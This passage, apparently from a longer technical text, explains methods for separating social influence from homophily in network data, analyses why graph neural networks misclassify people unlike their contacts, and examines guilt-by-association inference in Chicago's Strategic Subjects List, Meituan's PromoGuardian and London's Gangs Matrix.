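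Econometricians have relaxed some of these conditions, though mostly for other questions. *Identification and Estimation of Network Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Zeleneev, 2019; revised February 2026) presents a method that does not require knowing how many hidden traits there are or how they combine. Two people with the same hidden traits should interact with everyone else in the same way, once the analysis accounts for their recorded traits, so the method matches people whose interactions with others are similar. However, it estimates what drives the interactions, such as how much a shared language increases trade between countries, and not whether one party's behaviour changes another's.

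Starck (2026), in *Improving control over unobservables with network data*, works with sparse networks, which the group model handles poorly. The method assumes that people become choosier as the pool of possible friends grows, so that friends become increasingly alike in their hidden traits. This homophily lets a person's friends serve as the comparison group. Applied to pupils' test scores, the method estimated a larger effect of parental involvement than ordinary regression did. But this is the effect of a pupil's own parents, and the method assumes away influence between friends by treating the involvement of friends' parents as making no difference.

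### Contacts who cannot exert influence

Some contacts resemble a person but cannot influence them. If these contacts' behaviour still predicts the person's, the cause must be similarity or shared surroundings.

In *Wives and Ex-Wives*, Elwert and Christakis (2008) tested whether similarity between spouses explains the widowhood effect, the rise in mortality after the death of a spouse. Losing a wife may harm a man's health, but couples also tend to be alike, so two unhealthy people may have married each other. In a sample of more than a million elderly Americans, they compared how men's mortality changed after the death of a current wife and after the death of an ex-wife. A man chose both women, but the death of an ex-wife should have little or no effect on him. They found strong evidence that a current wife's death raised her husband's mortality and no statistically significant evidence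 that an ex-wife's death did. They concluded that similarity between spouses explains little of the widowhood effect.

The comparison requires that men resemble their ex-wives as much as their current wives, and couples who divorced may have been less alike to begin with. A moderate association can also fail to reach significance if few ex-wives died during the study. Shared surroundings are another problem, since a current wife has recently lived in the same home and an ex-wife has not. Elwert and Christakis say that their test addresses only one type of shared exposure. *The Effects of Marital Status, Fertility, and Bereavement on Adult Mortality* still lists such exposures as a possible source of bias, although it reports a consensus that the effect is causal.

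Statisticians call this kind of comparison a negative control. In its simplest form, the researcher subtracts the association for contacts who cannot exert influence from the association for ordinary friends. If the coefficients are 0.10 and 0.30, the estimate of influence is 0.20. If those contacts were only half as similar to the person as the friends were, their coefficient would be 0.05, and subtraction would give 0.25 instead.

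A pair of negative controls can remove the need for equal similarity. Suppose someone recorded how often Ian and Joey rode roller coasters before they met. Let *N* be Ian's rides and *Z* be Joey's. Both reflect a thrill-seeking disposition, but neither has any effect of its own on whether Ian jumps off a bridge now. In a linear model, with every quantity scaled to have a variance of one,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_{\text{Joey}},Y_{\text{Ian}})=\beta+r\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_{\text{Joey}},N)$$

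$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y_{\text{Ian}})=\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y_{\text{Joey}})+r\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z,N)$$

where *r* is the effect of Ian's disposition on his jumping divided by its effect on his rides. A researcher with data on many pairs of friends can calculate every covariance, which leaves two equations in two unknowns. If they come out as 0.30 = *β* + 0.05*r* and 0.15 = 0.25*β* + 0.05*r*, then *β* is 0.20 and *r* is 2. Disposition can therefore affect jumping twice as strongly as it affects riding without spoiling the estimate.

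The method fails if riding roller coasters gave Ian his taste for jumping, or if stories of Joey's childhood rides inspired him to jump. It also fails if a trait unrelated to roller coasters, such as recklessness, both brought the friends together and made them jump. The method therefore replaces the assumption that no hidden trait matters with the assumption that the controls reflect every hidden trait that does.

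### Assigning exposure or contacts at random

Randomisation makes two groups alike on average in every trait, including traits nobody has thought of. Facebook randomised what people saw of their friends' behaviour without changing who their friends were. Schools, universities and armies sometimes randomise the contacts instead, for example by assigning roommates at random.

The peers someone is assigned are often not the ones who matter most to them. *Estimating Social Effects with Randomized and Observational Network Data* (Chan, Estrada and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Air Force Academy, where cadets assigned to squadrons then formed friendships with others of similar ability. Studying whole squadrons could miss how friends influence each other, while studying friends reintroduces confounding by homophily.

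Chan and colleagues combine the two networks, using data from Hong Kong high schools where teachers assigned the seats and pupils chose their own study partners. They use the seating as an instrument for study partnerships. This requires that seatmates be more likely to study together, that the seating be unrelated to pupils' hidden traits, and that sitting together affect test scores only through studying together. On those assumptions, they found that study partners substantially raised each other's mathematics scores.

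In a hypothetical class, half the pupils are seated by lot next to a strong mathematician, and this seating serves as the instrument. Of these pupils, 40% end up with a strong study partner, compared with 20% of the others, and their average score is one point higher. If the seat affects scores only through study partners, 20 extra partnerships per 100 pupils raised the average by one point, so each partnership raised a pupil's score by five points. But pupils also talk to their neighbours in class. If half of the one-point gain came from that, a strong study partner adds only 2.5 points, and the method's estimate is twice the true effect. The assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through the intended channel is the one most open to doubt in the Hong Kong study.

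In exchange, the method requires no theory of how pupils choose their partners. It also allows behaviour to shape ties, which the theorem's causal diagram did not. That would be valuable for studying networks of payments or joint arrests, if researchers could find a suitable instrument.

In *Regression with Observational Multilayered Network Data*, Estrada, Huynh and colleagues (2026) estimate peer effects without randomisation. They study citations of articles in leading economics journals, using ties between graduates of the same doctoral programme as an instrument for ties between co-authors, and find positive peer effects. Alumni ties have the advantage of predating the articles, but graduates of one department share teachers, research topics and a reputation, all of which could affect citations without any co-authorship. Dropping randomisation makes the method applicable to far more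 data sets, but it also makes the main assumption harder to believe.

An experiment can also give a wrong estimate, because people in a network have several contacts. If a bank closes a random half of its known mule accounts, some customers will have dealt with accounts in both halves. The closures then also affect some customers linked to the accounts left open, so a simple comparison of the halves may understate the effect.

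### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

A researcher who doubts all of these assumptions can still report a range. In the example with 1,000 pairs of bank customers, influence caused between none and all of the 60 new cases in year two, provided that a contact's example never discourages anyone.

Narrower bounds need further assumptions. According to Shalizi and McFowland, VanderWeele's bounds require the hidden trait to be binary and not to interact with anything else. Ver Steeg and Galstyan leave the trait unrestricted but assume that the rules by which each person's behaviour changes stay the same over time, which would exclude behaviour that people grow into or out of.

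Sensitivity analysis, which VanderWeele applied to the obesity study, starts from the result and calculates how strong a hidden trait would have to be to explain it. Suppose a yes-or-no trait multiplies the chance of adopting a service by *g*, whatever a person's friends do. If a share *p*₁ of people with an adopter friend have the trait, compared with a share *p*₀ of their matches, then without any influence the first group would adopt more often by a factor of

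$$\frac{1+(g-1)p_1}{1+(g-1)p_0}$$

For Yahoo! Go, users with an adopter friend were about 3 times as likely to adopt as their matches. Suppose half of the users with an adopter friend loved gadgets, compared with a tenth of their matches. If gadget lovers were five times as likely as others to adopt, the trait would account for a factor of 2.1, leaving a factor of 1.4 for influence. Gadget lovers would have to be 11 times as likely as others to adopt for the trait to explain the whole difference. A trait less than three times as common among users with an adopter friend as among their matches could not explain the whole difference, however strongly it predicted adoption.

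Researchers can usually only guess whether such a strong trait is plausible, but the Facebook experiment offers some guidance. After Eckles and Bakshy adjusted for age, gender and general activity, their estimate was still about 2.9 times the experimental result. An error that large would account for nearly all of the apparent influence on adoption of Yahoo! Go. When they adjusted for all 3,719 inputs, their estimate was only 1.1 times the experimental result, and an error of that size would reduce the threefold effect to 2.7. The error in the Yahoo data is probably somewhere in between, because the data included detailed browsing records but no past use of Yahoo! Go, which had just launched.

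### Average effects and single cases

All of these methods estimate averages. Ogburn defines a contact's influence as the expected difference in a person's outcome if the contact's earlier outcome had been one value instead of another. If the person has several contacts, this definition is incomplete until the researcher specifies the other contacts' outcomes. For example, if Alex's weight depends on both Andy's and Ari's, Andy's weight has no single effect on Alex's.

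An average effect, even from a perfect experiment, does not establish why a particular person acted. Suppose a bank closes half of its known mule accounts at random. Of every 100 customers with a mule contact whose account stayed open, ten go on to launder money, compared with six of every 100 whose contact's account was closed. Perhaps six in every 100 would launder money in any case, and an active mule draws in four more. But the figures would be the same if active mules drew in ten people and scared off six others who would otherwise have laundered money, and then all ten, not just four, would have acted because of their contact.

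The bank could reasonably dismiss the second story as far-fetched. It would then know that four in ten of these customers would have stayed out of trouble if it had closed the contact's account, but not which ones, because it never sees the same customer under both conditions. It could calculate separate percentages for new and long-standing customers, or for people with one contact and people with many, but each would still be an average over customers who were affected by the contact's example and customers who were not.

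## How graph neural networks misjudge people unlike their contacts

A classifier that uses ties can be right about most people, but it is most likely to misjudge those unlike their contacts, such as an honest customer who has dealt mostly with money mules. A mule whose contacts are all honest may escape notice for the same reason. Researchers have often found graph neural networks less accurate in such cases, but they have disagreed about why, and the reason affects which remedies could work.

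### When ties become a shortcut

A shortcut works on the training population but fails elsewhere, and to make "fails" exact, one needs a second model for comparison. Let *g* be a model that uses the pattern and *g*₀ a model trained on the same people without it. Write *R* for a model's error rate, *P* for the training population and *Q* for some other population or a subgroup of *P*. The pattern is a shortcut for *Q* if

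$$R_P(g)<R_P(g_0)\quad\text{and}\quad R_Q(g)>R_Q(g_0)$$

If using customers' ties lowered a bank's overall error rate but raised the error rate for honest customers with several flagged contacts, ties would be a shortcut with respect to that group.

*Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) defines shortcuts as parts of the graph that correlate with the label without causing it. By that definition, Ben's conduct is a shortcut for predicting Ana's if the two are merely alike, but not if he taught her. Ordinary network data is not enough to determine which is true, but comparing error rates requires only correct labels.

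### Four unlike contacts

Suppose honest customers send on 20% of their incoming money within a day and money mules send on 80%. A bank that looked only at each customer's own record could use a 50% threshold and classify everyone correctly. The simplest graph neural network instead averages each customer's figure with those of their contacts. Hugo is honest, but all four of his contacts are mules, so his average is (20 + 4 × 80)/5, or 68%, and the model classifies him as a mule.

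| Contacts of the customer's own kind | Average for an honest customer | Average for a mule |
|---|---|---|
| Four of four | 20% | 80% |
| Three | 32% | 68% |
| Two | 44% | 56% |
| One | 56% | 44% |
| None | 68% | 32% |

Errors begin when three of the four contacts are unlike the customer. Moving the cutoff would not solve the problem, because Hugo has the same average as a mule with three mule contacts. If the model keeps only the averages, no later step can tell the two apart. GraphSAGE keeps a person's own number separate from the contacts' average, so it would still have 20% and 80% for Hugo, and 80% and 65% for the mule.

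Having both numbers doesn't guarantee that a model will use them well. Loveland and colleagues worked out a similar case exactly. In their model, every training case has *d* contacts, a share *h* of whom have the same label, and each case's own data reveal its label perfectly. If a new person's local homophily is *h* + *α*, the scores for the right and wrong labels are

$$1+b\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad -b\alpha,\qquad b=\frac{d}{1+d(2h-1)}$$

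With four contacts and *h* = 0.8, *b* is 1.18. If none of the contacts share the person's true label, *α* is −0.8, and the right label scores 0.06 while the wrong one scores 0.94.

If the model keeps a person's own data separate, the formula changes to

$$b'=\frac{d^2(2h-1)}{1+d^2(2h-1)^2}$$

Loveland and colleagues report that this value is often much smaller, so unusual contacts do less damage, but in this example it is 1.42, which is slightly worse. The formula corresponds to the smallest weights that fit the training labels. In a typical training case, the combined data from the contacts point in the same direction as the person's own data but are 2.4 times as strong, so the smallest weights rely on the contacts 2.4 times as heavily. A model that ignored contacts would classify everyone correctly, but training does not favor that model, because both models fit the training data perfectly.

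### Rarity or lost information

The first explanation of these errors was that such cases are rare in training. In *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) proved an upper limit on a model's error for any group of test cases. The limit rises with the distance between the group's averaged data and the nearest training cases. An upper limit can rise without the error rising, so they also tested four graph neural networks on three citation networks of scientific papers. They sorted the test papers into five groups by distance, and accuracy fell as distance grew in all but one combination of model and citation network.

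A graph-blind model, a neural network that uses only each case's own data, also did worse on the distant papers. Ma and colleagues suspected this happened because linked papers have similar contents. When they added noise to the contents, the decline disappeared for the graph-blind model on two of the three datasets but persisted for the graph neural networks.

The choice of training cases also mattered. When Ma and colleagues took one class's training papers from the centre of the network and the other classes' from the edges, the graph neural networks wrongly assigned many more papers to the first class. The model that ignored the graph was much less affected. A bank whose investigators mostly catch well-connected mules could similarly get more false alarms.

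Loveland and colleagues applied the idea of rarity to local homophily. If most training cases resemble their contacts, the model has few examples of cases that don't, so those should be harder to classify. The reverse should hold where contacts usually differ. The formula also predicts this reversal, since *b* turns negative when *h* is low enough, and additional similar contacts then reduce the score for the right label. Loveland and colleagues found both patterns in artificial networks, and both weakened when they spread local homophily more evenly across the cases. On two real networks with strong homophily, the graph-blind model outperformed every graph neural network on the cases that mostly differed from their contacts.

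Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks*, put more emphasis on averaging, which they illustrate with colours. Suppose cases in one class start out blue, cases in the other start out red, and most have contacts of their own colour. The model learns to associate red with the second class. Averaging turns a blue case with red contacts red, so the model puts it in the wrong class.

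To measure the loss of accuracy, they trained models only on cases that followed a network's majority pattern and tested them on the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for GCN, a standard graph neural network that averages over contacts, and for a graph-blind model. PubMed and ogbn-arxiv are networks of papers with strong homophily, while Squirrel and Chameleon are networks of Wikipedia pages that mostly link to pages with other labels.

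| | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, random test cases | 89.2 | 73.0 | 58.1 | 75.1 |
| GCN, minority cases | 51.0 | 34.9 | 32.1 | 43.4 |
| Graph-blind, minority cases | 68.4 | 33.2 | 24.6 | 34.8 |

On PubMed, ties were a shortcut by the definition above, because they helped overall but hurt on the minority cases. On the other three networks, GCN also did badly on the minority cases, but the graph-blind model did no better, so averaging can't be the only reason those cases are hard.

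The experiment also could not separate the two explanations, because it removed the minority pattern from training. Mao and colleagues do not treat averaging as the only cause either. Their upper limit on the error depends on both how far a group's local homophily is from that of the training cases and the distance that Ma and colleagues identified.

### A test that separates the two explanations

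Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, set out to separate homophily and rarity. They registered their questions and methods in July 2026, before running the experiments. They compared six graph neural networks and a model that ignores the graph on five datasets, and trained each model 30 times on each dataset under each training procedure.

In two of the datasets, average local homophily is above one half, so cases unlike their contacts are rare. The other three average below one half, so the rare cases are those that resemble their contacts. If rarity makes cases hard to classify, the rare cases should be harder in all five datasets.

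Ness and colleagues subtracted each model's F1 score on the rare cases from its score on all test cases, so a positive gap means the rare cases were harder. The gaps in the table are adjusted for differences in difficulty between classes, because the harder classes may be more common among the rare cases.

| Dataset | Rare cases | Gap, graph-blind model | Gap, six graph neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
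| PubMed | Unlike their contacts | 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.36 |
| ogbn-arxiv | Unlike their contacts | 0.11 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| Roman-empire | Like their contacts | −0.02 | −0.10 to 0.11 |
| Amazon-ratings | Like their contacts | −0.19 | −0.51 to −0.29 |
| arxiv-year | Like their contacts | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.06 |

The Amazon-ratings results are the clearest evidence against rarity as the explanation. Products that resemble their contacts are rare in that dataset, yet they were easier for every model to classify than the more common products that differ from their contacts. The results for Roman-empire are mixed, and those for arxiv-year slightly favour rarity. Ness and colleagues conclude that being unlike one's contacts explains the results about as well as rarity does, and that they have no clear evidence that rare cases are hard when they resemble their contacts.

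On PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, the graph-blind model scored higher on the rare cases than any of the other six models. It still had a gap, which on PubMed was more than half as large as the gaps of the graph neural networks. Part of the difficulty therefore has nothing to do with how a model uses ties, perhaps because a paper that mostly cites work from another field is itself unusual.

Ness and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the ties of rare cases after the models were trained, without changing how many ties any case had. On PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, giving rare papers more contacts of their own kind improved the predictions, compared with random changes. On arxiv-year, they made the rare papers less like their contacts and therefore more typical of the network. This should have helped if rarity had been the problem, but the predictions got worse.

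They then tested whether the models had lost the information needed to classify the rare cases. The early part of each model combines data across ties and produces a list of numbers for each case. A smaller part, called the head, processes each case's list separately, and its final layer produces a score for each class. Ness and colleagues retrained the final layer alone, the whole head, or the entire model, each time giving more weight to the local-homophily groups with the largest errors. If retraining only the final layer or the head achieves most of the improvement from retraining the entire model, the early part must have preserved the information. The table gives F1 scores on the rare cases in PubMed for three of the models.

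| Model | Before | Final layer retrained | Head retrained | Everything retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.532 | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
| GCN | 0.512 | 0.537 | 0.620 | 0.634 |
| ACM-GCN | 0.557 | 0.562 | 0.575 | 0.658 |

Retraining the final layer alone recovered 71% of the available gain for GraphSAGE but only 21% for GCN, where retraining the whole head recovered 89%. Even retraining the whole head recovered only 18% for ACM-GCN, which was designed for networks with many unlike contacts. The recovered share was measurable in 17 combinations of model and dataset. Retraining the final layer recovered more than 70% of the gain in eight of them, and retraining the head did so in 13.

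This is good evidence that these models often contained the information but used it poorly. It doesn't show that averaging is harmless, because all six designs let a case's own data bypass the averaging in some way. Even this version of GCN adds the result of each round to the previous list instead of replacing it. Hugo's 68% has no such bypass, so retraining after the averaging step could not distinguish him from the mule with the same average. Where retraining failed, as with ACM-GCN, the information may have been missing, or the method may not have found it.

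Retraining often improved predictions for the rare cases but made them worse for everyone else. It also required knowing the local homophily of each training case, which Ness and colleagues calculated from the true labels of the whole network, including labels hidden from the models. A bank that has investigated only a few of its customers could not calculate it this way.

### Networks of people

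The five datasets contain scientific papers, products and words. Bechler-Speicher et al. (2025), in *Position*, warn that many datasets used to test graph models represent the underlying data poorly. Even a good dataset of citations might be a bad guide to payments or joint arrests, since people don't choose to be arrested together the way authors choose what to cite.

In *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, Loveland and Koutra (2024) tested models on three networks of people. The models predicted which of 11,758 workers on a crowdsourcing platform had been banned, the occupations of 69,949 users of the social network Pokec, and the majors of 7,016 students on Facebook. Each model was tested once on a random sample and once on people whose local homophily was uncommon in the training data. The table shows how much higher each model's F1 score was than that of a model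 that ignored the network.

| Prediction | GCN, random sample | GCN, uncommon homophily | GraphSAGE, random sample | GraphSAGE, uncommon homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned workers | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Occupation on Pokec | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Students' majors | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Ties were a shortcut for the crowdworkers, improving predictions for the random sample but worsening them for people with uncommon homophily. For the other two groups, ties still helped a little or did no harm. Predicting which workers were banned is the closest of the three tasks to fraud detection, but one network is not enough to conclude that fraud models fail in the same way.

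Unequal treatment can increase even when accuracy hardly changes. On Pokec, Loveland and Koutra measured how differently each model treated men and women when predicting occupations. Compared with the graph-blind model, GraphSAGE's disparity was 0.15 lower for the random sample but 0.08 higher for people with uncommon local homophily. Models designed to be fair mostly started with smaller disparities than the standard ones but tended to lose more of that advantage when local homophily was uncommon.

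Fraud networks also differ from most of these datasets because fraud is rare. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts*, point out that telephone scammers mostly contact legitimate users. In the earlier example of a million bank customers with ten contacts each, 30% of a flagged customer's contacts were flagged on average. If contacts' labels are independent, about 85% of flagged customers have fewer than five flagged contacts, while practically no unflagged customer has more than five. Nearly all the customers who differ from most of their contacts are therefore flagged, and a model that gave each customer the label most of their contacts have would miss them.

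The innocent people at risk are harder to find. The rule that marked everyone with at least two flagged contacts wrongly marked 2,144 people, and 2,104 of them had exactly two. Those 2,104 people each had ten contacts, eight of them unflagged like themselves, so their local homophily was 0.8. Ness and colleagues would have put them in the group with the highest local homophily, together with customers who have no flagged contacts at all. An audit that splits errors by local homophily would need much finer groups to reveal them.

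### Using ties that contain no information

Graph neural networks can rely on ties even when the ties have nothing to do with the label. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, created a task in which each example was a whole graph with randomly drawn ties, and its label depended only on the sum of its points' data. A graph neural network classified 94.5% of the examples correctly with the ties and 97.5% without them. Setting the weights on contacts' data to zero would have removed the ties' influence, but training did not do this.

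They also proved that more data does not always fix this. A simple linear network trained on unlimited examples of one kind of random graph can misclassify at least a quarter of the examples of another kind, even though the labels in both follow the same rule, which ignores ties.

The cause is similar to the one in Loveland and colleagues' example. If every point has *r* ties, adding up the contacts' data over the whole graph gives *r* times the sum of the points' own data. Training favours small weights, so it puts *r* times as much weight on contacts' data as on a point's own. With five ties each, a point's data count 1 + 5 × 5 = 26 times as much as they would if the point had no ties. This does no harm while everyone has five ties, because all the data are multiplied equally. But in a new graph, a point with 20 ties would count 101 times as much, nearly four times the weight of a point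 with five. In tests by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, such a model's accuracy fell from 100% on graphs where every point had the same number of ties to 75.9% on graphs where one point was tied to all the others.

The effect was smaller on real data. A standard graph neural network scored 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points lower than a model without ties on three social-network datasets, and 2.3 points higher on two others. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs, and the task was to classify whole networks, not individuals. Still, the results support Bechler-Speicher and colleagues' advice to always train a second model without ties. *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument that smoothing data across ties can increase a model's reliance on patterns specific to one graph.

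### Removing shortcuts

One remedy from Bechler-Speicher and colleagues is to add ties between points that have few, so that the number of ties per point becomes more equal, and to mark the added ties so that the model can distinguish them from the originals. This improved all four graph neural networks they tested on all 11 of their real datasets, usually by one to four percentage points.

Methods published in 2026 try to remove particular shortcuts. Wang and colleagues focus on small patterns of ties that recur throughout a network, such as a ring. They built artificial networks in which each point's label first matched its pattern, then changed labels so that more ties joined points with different labels. As the share of such ties rose from 10% to 50% in one network, GCN's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 54.5%. Some of this drop was inevitable because the points in each pattern had identical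 data, so the model could use only the ties.

Wang and colleagues' method, CD-GNN, is meant to separate recurring patterns from the parts of the network that determine the label. They report that it beats existing methods on networks in which many contacts are unlike each other. But the separation depends on a causal diagram they drew themselves, and better predictions do not prove that the diagram is right.

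A general method for removing shortcuts did poorly when Ness and colleagues adapted it to local homophily. The method reweights the training cases so that a case's homophily group no longer helps predict its class. On PubMed, it raised F1 on the rare cases by at most 0.043, while the retraining used in their main experiment raised it by as much as 0.162.

Younesian and colleagues instead ask people to correct the model. For each training graph, their method measures how sensitive the prediction is to each point's data, and an expert marks the points that should not matter. Training then minimises

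$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{j\ \text{irrelevant}}s_j^2}{\sum_{j}s_j^2}$$

where *s* with subscript *j* is the sensitivity to point *j* and *λ* sets how much the corrections count. The fraction is the share of the model's total sensitivity that falls on irrelevant points, so the model cannot reduce it just by becoming less sensitive to everything.

Younesian and colleagues tested the method on artificial graphs with two classes, in which the colour of some added points revealed the label during training but not afterwards. Without corrections, four graph neural networks got between 51 and 60% right, not much better than guessing. With corrections for every training graph, they got between 71 and 74%, although results varied widely from run to run. On images of handwritten digits converted to graphs, the corrections raised one model's accuracy from 0.2 to 33.4% but slightly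 lowered another's. The researchers also tried correcting less than a fifth of the training graphs, chosen by various rules. This usually helped less, and no rule worked best for every model.

In these tests, the researchers knew which points were irrelevant because they had added the misleading colours themselves. A bank investigator would have to decide which of a customer's contacts the model should ignore. In Hugo's case, the investigator would already have to know that his dealings with four mules were innocent.

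## Guilt by association: the inference and how it fails

Anyone who judges Hugo by the company he keeps will take him for a money mule, with or without a neural network. Guilt by association, inferring that a person has a trait because the person's contacts have it, has a reputation as a fallacy, but it is better understood as an argument from probability that is sometimes sound. A bank that suspects Ana of laundering money because she has a tie to Ben relies on five premises:

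1. Money laundering clusters along a certain kind of tie, such as repeated payments between private accounts.
2. Ana's tie to Ben is of that kind, and not, for example, rent for a spare room.
3. Ben really is a mule.
4. Investigators did not flag Ben, or the other customers who make laundering look clustered, because of their ties.
5. Mules are common enough that a customer who fits the pattern is likely to be one.

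Police forces, an intelligence agency and an online retailer have all used versions of this argument. In each case at least one premise was weak, though not always the one critics focused on.

### Chicago's list of likely victims

The best evidence for clustering comes from gun violence. The sociologist Andrew Papachristos and his co-authors studied how a person's risk of becoming a victim depends on social connections to earlier victims, and the Chicago police built a prediction model on that research. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version of the resulting Strategic Subjects List, which the police issued in March 2013.

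The model had two inputs, both based on co-arrests. The first was the number of people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims. The second was the number of victims one step further away, who had been arrested with someone arrested with the subject. Both counts covered five years and gave more weight to recent arrests. The model estimated the subject's risk of becoming a homicide victim, not of killing anyone.

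Saunders and colleagues report how many people died by homicide in the year after the list came out.

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.70% |
| Arrest record and a co-arrest link to a victim | 17,754 | 64 | 0.36% |
| Arrest record but no such link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| No arrest record | About 2 million | 85 | Under 0.005% |

Among people with an arrest record, those with a link to a victim were 12 times as likely to die by homicide as those without one. They made up 2% of people with arrest records but, together with the people on the list, accounted for a sixth of the city's homicide victims. A programme that offered them help could therefore reach many future victims while approaching relatively few people. The comparison does not adjust for age or neighbourhood, but finding people in danger doesn't require knowing whether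 violence spreads along the ties or the people on both ends live dangerous lives.

This is a strong defence of using co-arrest links, but it only supports conclusions about who is likely to become a victim. The police treated the people on the list as "persons of interest". District commanders received no specific instructions about what to do with them, and most told their officers to contact them. The list did not distinguish dangerous people from likely victims. Many people are both, as Saunders and colleagues point out, but the model had not been tested on whether a link to a victim also predicts shooting someone.

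To measure the list's effect, the researchers needed a comparison group of similar people who were not on it. Each district was supposed to list its 20 highest scorers and anyone whose estimated risk was at least 500 times the ordinary level. Some districts had fewer high scorers than others, and police staff could add or remove names, so some people with high scores were left off. The researchers weighted the 17,754 people with a link to match the listed people in age, sex, race, arrest history and other recorded characteristics. After weighting, the comparison group was statistically equivalent to a sample of 273 people. The listed people still had somewhat higher average risk scores, 269 compared with 209, and the researchers adjusted for this difference in the final regressions.

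They found no detectable change in victimisation. People on the list were 0.80 times as likely to be shot and 1.04 times as likely to be murdered as the comparison group, and neither difference was statistically significant. With so few deaths, however, the study could not have detected even a large effect on murder. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 70% to almost a fourfold increase. The list also led to little preventive work that could have had an effect. In more than two-thirds of the commanders' presentations that the researchers observed, nobody mentioned the list.

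The only significant difference was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is based on nine people arrested from the list and five from the matched group, and its interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.7. The police told Saunders and colleagues that after a shooting, officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects. The researchers consider this a more likely explanation than a rise in shootings by people on the list, although they cannot rule out such a rise.

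The police replied that the evaluation concerned an obsolete model. According to Chicago magazine, they said in 2016 that version five, then in use, was more than three times as accurate, and that every district now paired the list with interventions such as home visits. Saunders answered that a better list would probably not change the findings, because officers did not know what to do with it. Both points seem fair. The results for two co-arrest counts are weak evidence about the accuracy of a later model with more inputs, but even a model that accurately predicts who is in danger doesn't identify who is likely to harm others.

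### Innocent customers at the same shop

Even if a trait clusters along one kind of tie, the records may show a different kind. Meituan, a large Chinese online retailer, loses money to customers who exploit its promotions. Some organisers recruit people to buy discounted oil, milk and beer for resale. Some local dealers who distribute the goods recruit friends and relatives to place small orders, which earn the dealer a cash bonus. *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han et al., 2025) describes a graph neural network built to find the participants. It links two customers if they bought the same product on the same day and shared something else, such as the shop, the promotion or the delivery details.

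These ties differ greatly in how well they separate fraudsters from other customers. Li and colleagues measured how much of a group's repeated buying together stayed inside the group, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ties through a shared promotion, the average was 0.89 for groups of fraudsters and 0.32 for ordinary groups. For ties through a shared shop, the averages were close, at 0.90 and 0.85, because everyone in a neighbourhood tends to use the same shops.

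Li and colleagues trained PromoGuardian on one week of data and tested it on the next. Of the people it flagged, 91% were fraudsters, and it found 70% of all the fraudsters. It wrongly flagged an estimated 8,431 people. The researchers examined the ten largest groups of these people and found that real fraud had taken place at all ten shops involved. The wrongly flagged customers had bought from the same shop as the fraudsters, often at about the same time. Of these customers, 92% had bought the popular products that the fraudsters targeted, and 79% had made fewer than five purchases in the period.

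The model had found the fraud but not who was taking part in it. Someone who buys discounted milk at a shop where a fraud ring is also buying milk is linked to the ring only in the database. This is a hard case for any classifier because most of the fraudsters also shopped normally. In the cases reported to Meituan, 82% of participants had done so in the previous month.

Li and colleagues say that the innocent customers they examined were not penalised, because Meituan applies further rules before it acts. The rules are based on how often a person buys and how much they spend, which is evidence about the person's own conduct. This safeguard is sensible and seems to have removed most of the errors. But when the researchers applied the rules to all the wrongly flagged customers, 479 were still rated medium risk. In a fraud ring that the paper describes elsewhere, Meituan suspended medium-risk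 users for a month.

### Victims on London's Gangs Matrix

A tie to someone labelled a gang member is evidence only if the label is correct. London's Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Violence Matrix after the 2011 riots to identify the most harmful gang members in each borough. The Matrix was a database, not a classifier trained on ties, but it supplied the kind of label that guilt by association starts from, so anyone who knew a person on it could appear to know a gang member.

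The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, investigated the Metropolitan Police's gangs database in 2018. The ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix* explains that the regulator accepted that the database had a valid purpose but found that the police were using it unlawfully. They had not properly distinguished victims of crime from offenders, and they had shared the data more widely than necessary. The police later removed hundreds of young people from the database.

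Wrong labels weaken every inference that starts from them. In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, Gil had a 30% chance of being flagged if investigators had examined one randomly chosen contact and found a mule. If half of such findings were wrong, and the errors fell on customers at random, Gil's chance of being a mule would be half of 30% plus half of 0.7%, or about 15%. This drop would not depend on anything Gil did, and his own file would not reveal the error.

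Mistakes about gang membership are unlikely to be random. Someone who has been attacked by a gang may live near its members, go to school with them and appear in the same police reports. If the police record that person as a member, suspicion can pass to friends and relatives whose only connection with the gang is that it hurt someone they know.

The evidence suggests that the Matrix was more than a list of people's friends, however. The *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022), by MOPAC, the London mayor's policing office, modelled who was on it and found that the strongest predictors were a person's own offences, including robbery, repeat offending and offending in a group, along with age and sex. Ethnicity was a weaker but significant predictor. Black people made up 80% of those on the Matrix, a higher share than among recorded violent offenders, and the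 difference in offending did not fully explain this.

The police linked 81% of the shootings that injured or killed someone in 2021 to gangs, but only 15% of knife injuries among people under 25. A gang label could therefore be useful for predicting shootings but nearly useless for predicting stabbings. The 81% depends on how the police decide that a crime is gang-related, and MOPAC warns that differences in definitions and recording make such figures uncertain.

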